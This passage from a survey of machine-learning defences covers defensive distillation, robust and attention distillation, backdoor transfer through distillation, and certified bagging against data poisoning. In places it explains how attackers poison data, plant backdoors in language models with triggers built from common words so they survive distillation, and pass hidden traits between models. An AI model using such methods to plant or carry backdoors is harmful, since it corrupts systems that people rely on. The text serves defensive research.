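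The same paper helps to show whether the apparent protection came from the soft labels or from the temperature, which the original experiments had left open. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, with no teacher, and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched a distilled network in both accuracy and resistance to attack. The soft labels, the original reason for using distillation, therefore seem to have contributed little.

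Katzir and Elovici also argued, more broadly, that a network can't block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn, because these attacks follow the same kind of gradient that training uses. But a usable gradient only gives the attacker a direction, and a small step in that direction may not change the class. Adversarially trained networks keep their gradients and still resist small changes better than ordinary networks do.

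### The extended version

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel proposed a new version of defensive distillation, meant to resist both transferred adversarial examples and attacks that use stronger optimisation. It keeps the two-network design but changes what the first network passes to the second. Both networks run at $T = 1$ throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits.

The new labels describe how uncertain the first network is about each training image. The defender measures this with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but here the defender leaves it on afterwards and runs each training image through the network 20 times. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ is the average squared distance of the logits from their mean, so it is high when the logits vary a lot from run to run.

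The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Each training image gets a label that divides the probability between its correct class and the outlier class:

$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest uncertainty of any training image. Papernot and McDaniel set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. They hoped the network would learn to put unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial examples, in the outlier class. They also added a term to the training loss to deal with very small changes.

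On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of these images as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel then ran a fast gradient attack, the saliency map attack and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which fooled the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. When the L2 size of the change was below 4, the new network recovered the correct class or flagged the input in a large share of cases for the first two attacks. Changes larger than 5 began to alter the digit itself.

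The Carlini-Wagner attack still had an "evasion window" when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5. This range is narrow, but that offers little protection because an attacker can try many values of $\kappa$.

The evidence that the new version does not rely on gradient masking is better than it was for the original method. If a defence merely hides its gradients, adversarial examples from another network should work much better than direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel made examples on defended and undefended networks with the same architecture and training data, and the examples fooled the new network about as often as direct attacks did. They called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST. They ran the two attacks that need more computation on fewer images, so those results are less certain.

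No one appears to have published an independent attack on the extended version of defensive distillation. This may reflect a lack of interest more than the strength of the defence, and the evidence for the defence still comes from its inventors' own tests.

### Text classifiers

The original method stopped the older attacks in image tests, but Soll, Hinz and colleagues found that it did not stop them in text tests in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). They trained small networks to sort news articles into four categories and to tell good film reviews from bad ones. They distilled at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and gave the ordinary labels a 10% weight alongside the soft labels.

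The attack goes through a text word by word, starting with the words that have the largest gradients. It deletes adverbs, and it replaces other words or adds new ones using a list of synonyms, common typing errors and words typical of one category. In one case, inserting "Yukos", a Russian oil company, into a report on Olympic basketball changed its predicted category from Sports to World.

| | News, undistilled | News, distilled | Reviews, undistilled | Reviews, distilled |
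|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average word changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

Attackers needed slightly more changes on average against the distilled networks, but a few difficult texts pushed the averages up. The median stayed at two changes for news and rose from three to at most four for reviews. Accuracy on reviews fell by between 6 and 10.5 percentage points, a larger drop than Soll and colleagues suggested when they called the distilled networks slightly less accurate.

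Soll and colleagues suggested that gradient masking has little effect here because the attack uses gradients only to decide which words to change first. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor does not change that order. They also used temperatures well below 100, so fewer gradients would have rounded to zero, although they did not measure this.

### Present-day use

Defensive distillation still appears in security guidance a decade after the attacks, including guidance from ENISA and MITRE. In 2026, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its work on web security, still listed it as a control against evasion in *Input threats*, part of an online guide. OWASP warns of doubts about the method's effectiveness and cites Carlini and Wagner's July 2016 paper. The entry's heading, "Adversarial Robust Distillation", is confusing because it is close to the usual name for a different method, distillation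 from an adversarially trained teacher.

Software libraries make defensive distillation easy to apply. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *art.defences.transformer.evasion* documents a function that will "return a robuster classifier". *How to Create Defenses*, a tutorial for the HEART testing library, which builds on the toolbox, presents the method as a way to "mask the gradients". In the tutorial's demonstration on 12 aerial and satellite images, the distilled model classifies 5 correctly under attack.

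That number is weak evidence of robustness, because the code reuses adversarial examples made earlier for an undefended model. In the tutorial's lesson on adversarial training, the adversarially trained model got 7 of the 12 old examples right, but only 4 after the code generated new ones for it. The section on distillation never tests the distilled model on new examples generated for it. The section also reports a black-box result labelled "defended", but the code computes it on the undistilled network.

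Some academic surveys are also misleading. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original success rates and credits the "remarkable improvement" to gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$, although that shrinkage was a symptom of gradient masking. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* accounts for Carlini and Wagner's results and recommends combining distillation with adversarial training and with methods that detect adversarial inputs. Such a combination may well be robust, but the other methods could provide all of the robustness. To find out, researchers would have to test the combination with and without distillation against an adaptive attack.

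*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how an attacker can exploit defensive distillation in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A malicious participant can use defensive distillation to make the model look robust, then reapply the temperature to restore the gradients and craft adversarial examples as usual.

Other researchers have kept the raised temperature but dropped the teacher. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports that language models trained at higher temperatures generally resist attacks on text better, and settles on $T = 10$. A large part of the method's appeal is its short training time, which was 1.1 times that of ordinary training, compared with 2.2 to 10.2 times for the adversarial training methods tested. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) combines temperature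 with adversarial training by applying it to the part of the loss that covers unaltered images. In preliminary tests, robustness rose with temperature, while ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

Such gains could again be the result of gradient masking. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues found that severe miscalibration of a text model's confidence, whether accidental or deliberate, masked its gradients and made it seem more robust than it was. Attackers could undo the effect by adjusting the temperature at test time, much as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2016. Raina and colleagues urged researchers to include this adjustment in every robustness test. They also reported that a suitable training temperature can improve robustness even against attackers who make the adjustment.

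## Distillation from a robust or clean teacher

Defensive distillation took its soft labels from an ordinary network and relied on a high training temperature, which only hid the gradients. Two later methods keep the teacher-student setup but use a teacher with a property the student lacks. The teacher in adversarially robust distillation already resists evasion attacks, while the one in neural attention distillation has already lost much of a backdoor that the student still contains.

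### Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 record

Adversarial training teaches a network on attacks against itself. For each batch of training images, the training program attacks the network in its current state, then updates it to give the altered images their correct labels. Formally, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

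The maximum picks the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the expectation averages over the training data. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the program approximates it with several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). A common variant, TRADES, trains on the unaltered images and penalises changes in the network's output under attack.

The method makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found the robust ones 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average.

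Those networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, so the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of only about 6/255 to fool a defensively distilled CIFAR-10 network.

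*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest robust accuracy at this budget, 75.28%. In July 2026, Bunzel still found it the best of 98 entries. The network classifies 93.63% of unaltered images correctly. Amini and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and added a step before each activation function that replaces values near their average with the average itself. They acknowledge that this masks gradients. An adaptive attack left the robust accuracy well above the original network's but reduced it slightly, so the true record is probably a little below 75.28%.

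The starting network came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90%, about how well people do on the attacked images. In roughly 10% of cases, the attack changes the image so much that the original label no longer fits. Reaching human level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

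### Adversarially robust distillation

The most robust networks are too large for a phone, and small networks gain less from adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, proposed training a small student to reproduce a large robust teacher's output even when the student is under attack. The student minimises

$$\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\, T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell\big(S^t(x),\, y\big)$$

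$S^t$ and $T^t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature $t$, and $\delta$ is the permitted change that most increases the student's classification loss $\ell$. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The factor $t^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which removes the second term.

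The teacher receives only the original image, so the defender can compute its outputs once and store them. The student receives the altered image, and the attack that alters it has to run again on the student at every update. As a result, the method took about 41 hours on one graphics card, the same as adversarial training. A faster version took about 5 hours but reached a robust accuracy of only 37%.

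Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30, but the protection does not depend on that value. When they distilled a robust teacher on unaltered images alone, the student's robust accuracy was between 38% and 39% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100, and 35% at a temperature of 1.

The table gives their main results for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. It has about 5% as many parameters as the larger teacher, a WideResNet. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

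| Training of MobileNetV2 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation, ordinary ResNet18 teacher | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Plain distillation, robust ResNet18 teacher | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Plain distillation, robust WideResNet teacher | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Robust distillation, robust ResNet18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
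| Robust distillation, robust WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |

Goldblum and colleagues present the 0% in the first row as confirmation that defensive distillation fails. Their procedure differs slightly from defensive distillation, because they seem to have trained their teacher at the normal temperature. The student's gradients therefore do not vanish, and a standard attack works immediately.

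Strengthening the attack changed the results little. With 1,000 steps instead of 20, robust accuracy was 49.98% for the student of the WideResNet and 46.51% for the adversarially trained network. With 100 random restarts, it was 50.30% and 46.79%. All of these attacks follow gradients, so they could miss gradient masking. AutoAttack, which appeared later, includes an attack that uses no gradients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, ran AutoAttack on their own MobileNetV2 networks and measured 48.67% for robust distillation and 45.11% for adversarial training, again a lead of about 3.5 points.

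Another of the original findings was that a student could be more robust than its teacher. A ResNet18 distilled from an identical network reached 51.21%, while the teacher reached 44.46%. But the teacher was weak, since Li, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with adversarial training alone and got 51.53% under a similar attack.

Their AutoAttack results also show that the advantage of robust distillation depends on the method it is compared with. On ResNet18, robust distillation reached 50.01% and standard adversarial training 48.04%. But squeeze training, a newer form of adversarial training that they had used for the teacher, also reached 50.01% without a teacher. On MobileNetV2, distillation outperformed squeeze training by about 1.5 points.

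### Successors and the problem of strong teachers

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed a successor called CGARD, which searches for two altered versions of each training image. One is meant to fool the student, and the other must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the original image. The student receives the first version as input and learns to match the teacher's predictions for both. On ResNet18, this gave a robust accuracy of 52.46%, compared with 54.33% for the teacher. This is a small improvement over the best earlier distillation method in the comparison, which reached 52.02% and was 1.32 points more accurate on ordinary images.

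These students are more than 20 points below the CIFAR-10 record, and using a more robust teacher doesn't always help. Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that it can make the student less robust. With a distillation method called RSLAD, a teacher with 56.94% robust accuracy produced a ResNet18 student with 52.21%, while the 73.71% teacher produced one with only 44.07%. With the stronger teacher, the original robust distillation method reached only 41.66%, less than the 46.46% that TRADES achieved on the same small network without a teacher.

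The common explanation that a small network can't imitate a much larger one can't fully explain the failure, because students of teachers with the same architecture also differed widely in robustness. Lee and Chung attribute it to overconfidence. An image altered to fool the student often has little effect on a very robust teacher, which still gives the correct class a probability near 1. Its soft labels are then almost the same as ordinary labels, and the student overfits to the attacks used in training. By the end of training, the student's robust accuracy on test images had fallen 5.44 points from its peak with the 73.71% teacher, compared with 0.15 points with the 56.94% teacher.

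One experiment tested this explanation by mixing the true labels into a good teacher's outputs. As the share of the true label increased, the student's predictions under attack varied more with the training data, and the student tended to overfit more. This is better evidence than the comparison between teachers, which differ in many other ways.

Their remedy, SAAD, gives more weight to training images whose altered versions, made using the student, leave the teacher uncertain. It raised the student of the 73.71% teacher to 50.34%. With a less confident teacher, it reached 52.69%, so even SAAD did not benefit from the strongest teacher. They also attacked students of another robust teacher using queries instead of gradients. The SAAD student's robust accuracy under these attacks was between 55% and 60%, higher than its 50.35% under AutoAttack. If the student's robustness came only from masked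 gradients, these attacks should have done better than AutoAttack.

In a later theoretical paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) identified training images that a given student cannot learn to classify robustly. They proved, for a simplified model of training, that confident labels on these images lead the student to memorise noise. They recommended choosing a teacher that is uncertain about these images, rather than simply the most robust one.

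All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds a lower bound by combining distillation with a training method that produces certificates. For CIFAR-10 at the much smaller budget of 2/255, it reports a student with a certified accuracy of 65.08% and a robust accuracy of 68.39%, so the student's true robustness lies between the two. The teacher had a higher robust accuracy, 72.41%, but almost no certified predictions. Gaining certificates lowered the student's ordinary accuracy by 9.46 points, and by almost 20 at 8/255.

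### Neural attention distillation

Neural attention distillation removes backdoors from a network obtained from an untrusted source. It assumes that the defender has a small set of clean training images. The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, or training the network further on these images. But clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so fine-tuning may leave those neurons largely intact.

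Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use the fine-tuned network as a teacher:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. The copy becomes the teacher.
2. Take the original backdoored network as the student and train it on the same clean images.
3. During this training, penalise the student for responding to different parts of an image from the teacher.

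The third step compares attention maps. A layer in an image network outputs a stack of grids called channels, each of which records where in the image the layer has detected some feature. The attention map $A$ adds up the squares of all the channels $F_i$, so it is large wherever the layer responds strongly:

$$A(F) = \sum_i |F_i|^2$$

The student's training loss is

$$\text{classification loss} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

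where $F_T^l$ and $F_S^l$ are the teacher's and student's outputs after the $l$-th of three groups of layers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern of responses counts.

Li, Lyu and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and tested six backdoor attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and the reflection attack on road signs. The table shows how often the model classified images with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class.

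| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch (BadNets) | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Patch computed from the network (Trojan) | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blend) | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Patch, with labels left correct | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| Wavy stripes (SIG) | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% |
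| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% |

Average accuracy on clean images fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, a slightly smaller drop than with fine-tuning. With clean data amounting to 1% of the training data, the attacks still succeeded 35.93% of the time on average, but with 20% they almost never did.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because Li, Lyu and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so can't measure how often it works. The researchers suggest raising $\beta$ until accuracy on clean images drops to the lowest acceptable level. A defender could do this, but the table doesn't show how well that rule works.

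Li, Lyu and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack. They put the trigger in the centre of the image, where the object usually is, because the defence redirects the network's responses away from the trigger. The defence still cut attack success to between 3.98% and 5.83%. This is a mild test, because the attacker only moved a patch and changed its contrast. A more determined attacker could train the backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, which would leave the teacher contaminated too. They left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

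The defence also does not fully stop attacks that were not designed to beat it. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, retested it on six known backdoor attacks and found that a non-negligible share of attempts still succeeded. Their version also matches the relationships between attention maps at different depths, and it reduced attack success by up to 94.85% compared with the original defence.

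### Faults that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can also pass a backdoor from teacher to student, but most standard backdoors do not survive it, because the student's training images lack the trigger and the teacher never displays the planted behaviour. *INK* (2023) describes tests of four standard backdoors, which usually failed to transfer. The student in these tests either had the same architecture and data as the teacher or differed from it in architecture, dataset or task.

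The same work introduces a backdoor that does pass from teacher to student. It makes the teacher mislabel the student's training images, which turns distillation into an ordinary poisoning attack. The backdoor worked about as often in the student as in the teacher, and sometimes more often.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Earlier backdoors mostly disappeared in distillation because attackers had chosen rare words or word fragments as triggers. De Muri and colleagues built a trigger from several common words or fragments. The teacher looks normal because the full combination is rare, but the individual parts appear often enough in the student's training text for the backdoor to transfer.

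Some apparent backdoors in student networks may be evasion attacks that transferred. *BackWeak* (2025) presents evidence that several earlier attacks on distillation worked mainly because their triggers were strong adversarial patterns, which can fool a network that has no backdoor. *BackWeak* instead uses a faint trigger that has almost no effect on a clean network. Lightly fine-tuning a clean teacher on this trigger planted a backdoor that passed to a variety of students on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class set of photographs.

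Distillation from a clean teacher can still produce a backdoored student. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, poisoned the images used for distillation and left the teacher untouched. The attacker alters images so that the teacher assigns them to the target class, then adds a trigger. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attack thus exploits the teacher's weakness to evasion to plant a backdoor in the student. Neural attention distillation likewise depends on its small training set being clean.

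A trait can even pass through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the 2025 experiments on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues, in which a language model instructed to be obsessed with cats generated sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on such numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a smaller open model.

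Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both had started from the same or nearly the same initial parameters. They argue that, in that case, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A defender who distils a suspect model therefore has a reason to initialise the student differently. Neural attention distillation rules this out because its teacher is a fine-tuned copy of its student.

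The cause is in dispute. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additions to a model and leaving its original parameters fixed. The paper tests open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the explanation covers the GPT results.

### Where the protection comes from

In adversarially robust distillation, most of the protection comes from training on altered images. When Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary, non-robust teachers, the MobileNetV2 students still reached robust accuracies of 44.61% and 42.51%, compared with about 50% for students of robust teachers. A robust teacher thus added roughly 6 to 8 points. Adversarial training with plain labels reached 46.90%, so the ordinary teachers' soft labels did no better than plain ones.

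A student trained only on unaltered images can gain some protection from a robust teacher, as the 38.21% in the earlier table shows. But that teacher became robust through adversarial training, so the protection still came from altered images. This kind of transfer is also unreliable. When the teacher was an adversarially trained WideResNet, the student's robust accuracy was only 5.46%.

In neural attention distillation, the protection comes from the clean images and from the way the method compares the two networks. Li, Lyu and colleagues tried training teachers from scratch on the clean 5% of the data, so these teachers had never contained the backdoor. Across five architectures, they cut the success of the BadNets attack from 100% to below 5%, but the student's accuracy on clean images fell to between 75% and 79%. Fine-tuning the backdoored network gives a more accurate teacher because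 the network keeps what it learned from the full dataset.

When the student matched the teacher's channels one by one instead of their combined attention map, the BadNets attack still succeeded 98.44% of the time. The proposed explanation is that trigger neurons barely respond to clean images, so comparing them individually does little to correct them, while comparing the combined map lets the correction reach them. The teacher must also be cleaner than the student. When the original backdoored network taught the fine-tuned one, attack success fell only slightly.

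## Bagging on random samples of the training data

Bagging trains each base model on its own random sample of the training data, or bag, which limits how many models the poisoned data can reach. Neural attention distillation, by contrast, tries to repair a network that poisoned data has already corrupted. Engineers have used bagging since the 1990s, often to reduce overfitting.

### Poisoned examples as outliers

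*Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2011) proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning and tested it on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detector. Such systems often learn from data that outsiders send. Earlier research had shown that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a statistical spam filter unusable by sending spam full of ordinary words, which the filter would learn to treat as signs of spam.

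Biggio and colleagues argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. An outlier lies far from the rest of the data and can pull a single model a long way towards it. Statisticians had already found that bagging weakens this pull, because each outlier is missing from some of the bags. Biggio and colleagues cite a 2004 paper on this, "Bagging equalizes influence". Bagging weakens the pull further if the defender draws the most outlying examples less often, which is the idea behind the weighted bagging in ENISA's list of techniques.

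Biggio and colleagues called their results preliminary and thought bagging could be "a very promising defence strategy". Their experiments supported this, but they had no proof of how much poison an ensemble can withstand.

Poisoned examples do not always look like outliers, however. Some backdoor attacks leave every label correct, and an attacker who expects weighting can make the poisoned examples resemble ordinary ones. Weighting also makes the ensemble learn less from unusual clean examples.

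### How large a bag should be

A small bag often contains no poisoned examples, so it can protect a model without the defender having to judge which examples look odd. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned and the defender fills each bag by drawing $k$ examples at random with replacement. Each draw has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the whole bag is clean with probability $0.999^k$.

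| Draws per bag | Chance that the bag is clean | Poisoned examples per bag, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 693 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 50,000 | about 2 in $10^{22}$ | 50 |

The last row is standard bagging, in which each bag is as large as the original dataset. Nearly every base model trains on about as much poisoned data as a single model would. Even one poisoned example appears in about 63% of full-size bags, so most of the models train on it.

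Full-size bags could still work if the defender weighted the sampling heavily against poisoned examples. If the defender drew each poisoned example a hundred times less often than a clean one, about 61% of the bags would contain no poison. But this requires a reliable way to recognise poisoned examples, and a defender who had one could delete them from the training data instead.

### The proof by Jia, Cao and Gong

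The calculation above gives the share of clean models, but it doesn't show whether poisoning could change a particular prediction. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) turned the calculation into a certificate for individual predictions.

The proof starts from the label probability $p_j$, which is the probability that a model trained on a random bag will assign a given test input to class $j$. The ensemble outputs the class with the highest label probability, as if models trained on every possible bag had voted. Let $A$ be that class and $B$ the runner-up.

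Now suppose an attacker alters $r$ of the $n$ training examples. The clean and poisoned datasets still share $n - r$ examples. A bag drawn entirely from the shared examples is equally likely under both datasets, and the training program treats it the same way in both cases. Only the other bags can vote differently. Their share is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k$$

In the worst case, all of these bags voted for $A$ before the attack and vote for $B$ after it. The attack then lowers $p_A$ by $q$ and raises $p_B$ by $q$, so $A$ certainly still wins if

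$$p_A - p_B > 2q$$

In words, the lead of the winning class must exceed twice the share of bags that the attacker can affect. The largest $r$ that satisfies this condition is the prediction's certified poisoning size. The formal proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, to find the worst case, and includes a negligible rounding term.

An attacker may also delete or insert examples, which changes the size of the dataset from $n$ to $n'$. If the two datasets share $m$ examples, the general condition is

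$$p_A - p_B > 1 + \left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^k - 2\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

This condition must hold for every dataset size $n'$ that the attacker could produce. The table lists the special cases and the lead each requires with 50 poisoned examples, a dataset of 50,000 examples and bags of 100.

| Attack | Required lead, $p_A - p_B$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete $r$ examples | more than $1 - (1 - r/n)^k$ | 0.095 |
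| Insert $r$ examples | more than $(1 + r/n)^k - 1$ | 0.105 |
| Alter $r$ examples | more than $2 - 2(1 - r/n)^k$ | 0.190 |

Altering an example is about twice as damaging as inserting or deleting one because it amounts to doing both. A vote of 60% to 40% would withstand 50 alterations in this case. With bags of 1,000, the required lead would be 1.26, but a lead can't exceed 1. Certification against 50 alterations becomes impossible at about 693 draws per bag, where half of the bags contain poison.

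Jia and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger $r$ from the two label probabilities alone. For any larger $r$, they construct a poisoned dataset and a training algorithm with the same label probabilities, under which $A$ loses or ties. The algorithm is artificial because it assigns classes to whole sets of bags in the way that best suits the attacker. A real network seldom changes its prediction because of one bad example in a bag of 100, so a real ensemble may withstand far more poison than its certificate covers. Proving that would require assumptions about how the base models learn.

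### From a thousand models to a certificate

There are $n^k$ possible bags, too many to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 base models on random bags and used their votes to estimate a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$. If the bounds overlap, the method abstains.

The confidence level is 99.9% for the whole test set. With 10,000 test images, each image gets a ten-thousandth of the permitted 0.1% chance of error, and the method divides this among the ten classes. The bounds are therefore cautious. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.982.

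With bags of 100 images, the certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% against an attacker who could alter, delete or insert 100 of the 60,000 training examples. By the formula, each certified prediction needed a lead of more than 0.31, such as 66% to 34%. The result depends on how easy MNIST is, because networks trained on only about ten examples of each digit had to agree on the correct answer often enough to reach that lead.

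CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small bags of images, and the experiments used a default bag size of 500 for it. Larger bags greatly reduce the number of altered examples the method can certify against. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models could certify a CIFAR-10 prediction against at most 65 altered examples, compared with 393 for MNIST with bags of 100.

Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off within each dataset. Larger bags raised accuracy when there was no attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. Training more models raised certified accuracy by tightening the bounds, while the confidence level made little difference.

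Transfer learning substantially improved the CIFAR-10 results. A network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, turned each image into a list of features. The base models then learned from these features in bags of only 100 examples. The certificate covers only the CIFAR-10 training data, so the defender must trust that nobody poisoned the ImageNet network.

The experiments also compared bagging with two earlier certified defences on the simpler task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. The first defence trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. The second added random noise to the training data. Bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, while both alternatives had 0%. The comparison is harsh on the noise-based method because its certificate is measured in changed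 pixels and labels rather than whole images. It had to cover 785 changed values to be certified against one poisoned example.

All of these figures come from clean training data, but a real defender's data may already be poisoned. The certificate is still useful because it applies in both directions. If a prediction is certified for 100 changes and the attacker made no more than 100, training on the original clean data would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since wrong predictions can be certified too. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the test input itself, such as a backdoor trigger that could fool even a clean model. Some later methods add random noise to test inputs to address this.

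### How many predictions one attack can change

Certified accuracy is normally calculated by checking, for each test input separately, whether some attack within the budget could change the prediction. But the attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all inputs, and the best choice for one input may be useless for another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, introduced a collective certificate for bagging, which bounds how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change.

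They illustrate the difference with three models that each classify three images. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can control any one model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Image 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Image 3 | right | right | wrong | right |

The attacker can flip the prediction on any single image by taking over a model that classifies it correctly, so none of the three predictions can be certified individually. But taking over model 1 doesn't change the vote on image 1, which model 1 already misclassifies, and the same is true of model 2 on image 2 and model 3 on image 3. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three predictions stays the same.

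For a real ensemble, Chen and colleagues record which training examples are in which bags and assume that the attacker fully controls every model whose bag changes. They then search for the set of poisoned examples that flips the most predictions. In the simplest version, each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables can't exceed the attacker's budget. This is an integer programming problem, and solving it exactly can take exponential time.

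One shortcut is to split the test inputs into small batches, find the worst attack on each batch and add up the damage. The total may overstate what a single attack can do, because the worst attack may differ between batches, so the resulting certificate is valid but may understate robustness. With one input per batch, the method reduces to ordinary individual certificates. Larger batches give better certificates if the solver finishes. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and on CIFAR-10, the full problem was too large to solve within the time limit of two seconds per test input, and splitting it into batches gave better results in most cases.

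The collective certificate improved most on individual certificates when the attacker's budget was small. With 20 models trained on a dataset of electricity prices, individual certificates allowed up to 142 changed predictions out of 10,000 when the attacker could affect one model. The collective certificate lowered this bound to 85. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because a single attack can then flip most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

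### Hash-based bagging

The same analysis showed that ordinary bagging is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the contents of the bags, because the attacker can choose to poison the examples that appear in the most bags. If more than half of the models have at least one example from some small set in their bags, poisoning that set leaves no prediction certified.

Random sampling puts some examples in more bags than others, so a small set of examples can reach more than half of the models. Suppose the defender draws 50 bags of 1,000 examples from CIFAR-10's 50,000. Each example appears in one bag on average, but by chance about two dozen appear in six or more. Five of these could reach more than half of the models if their bags overlap little.

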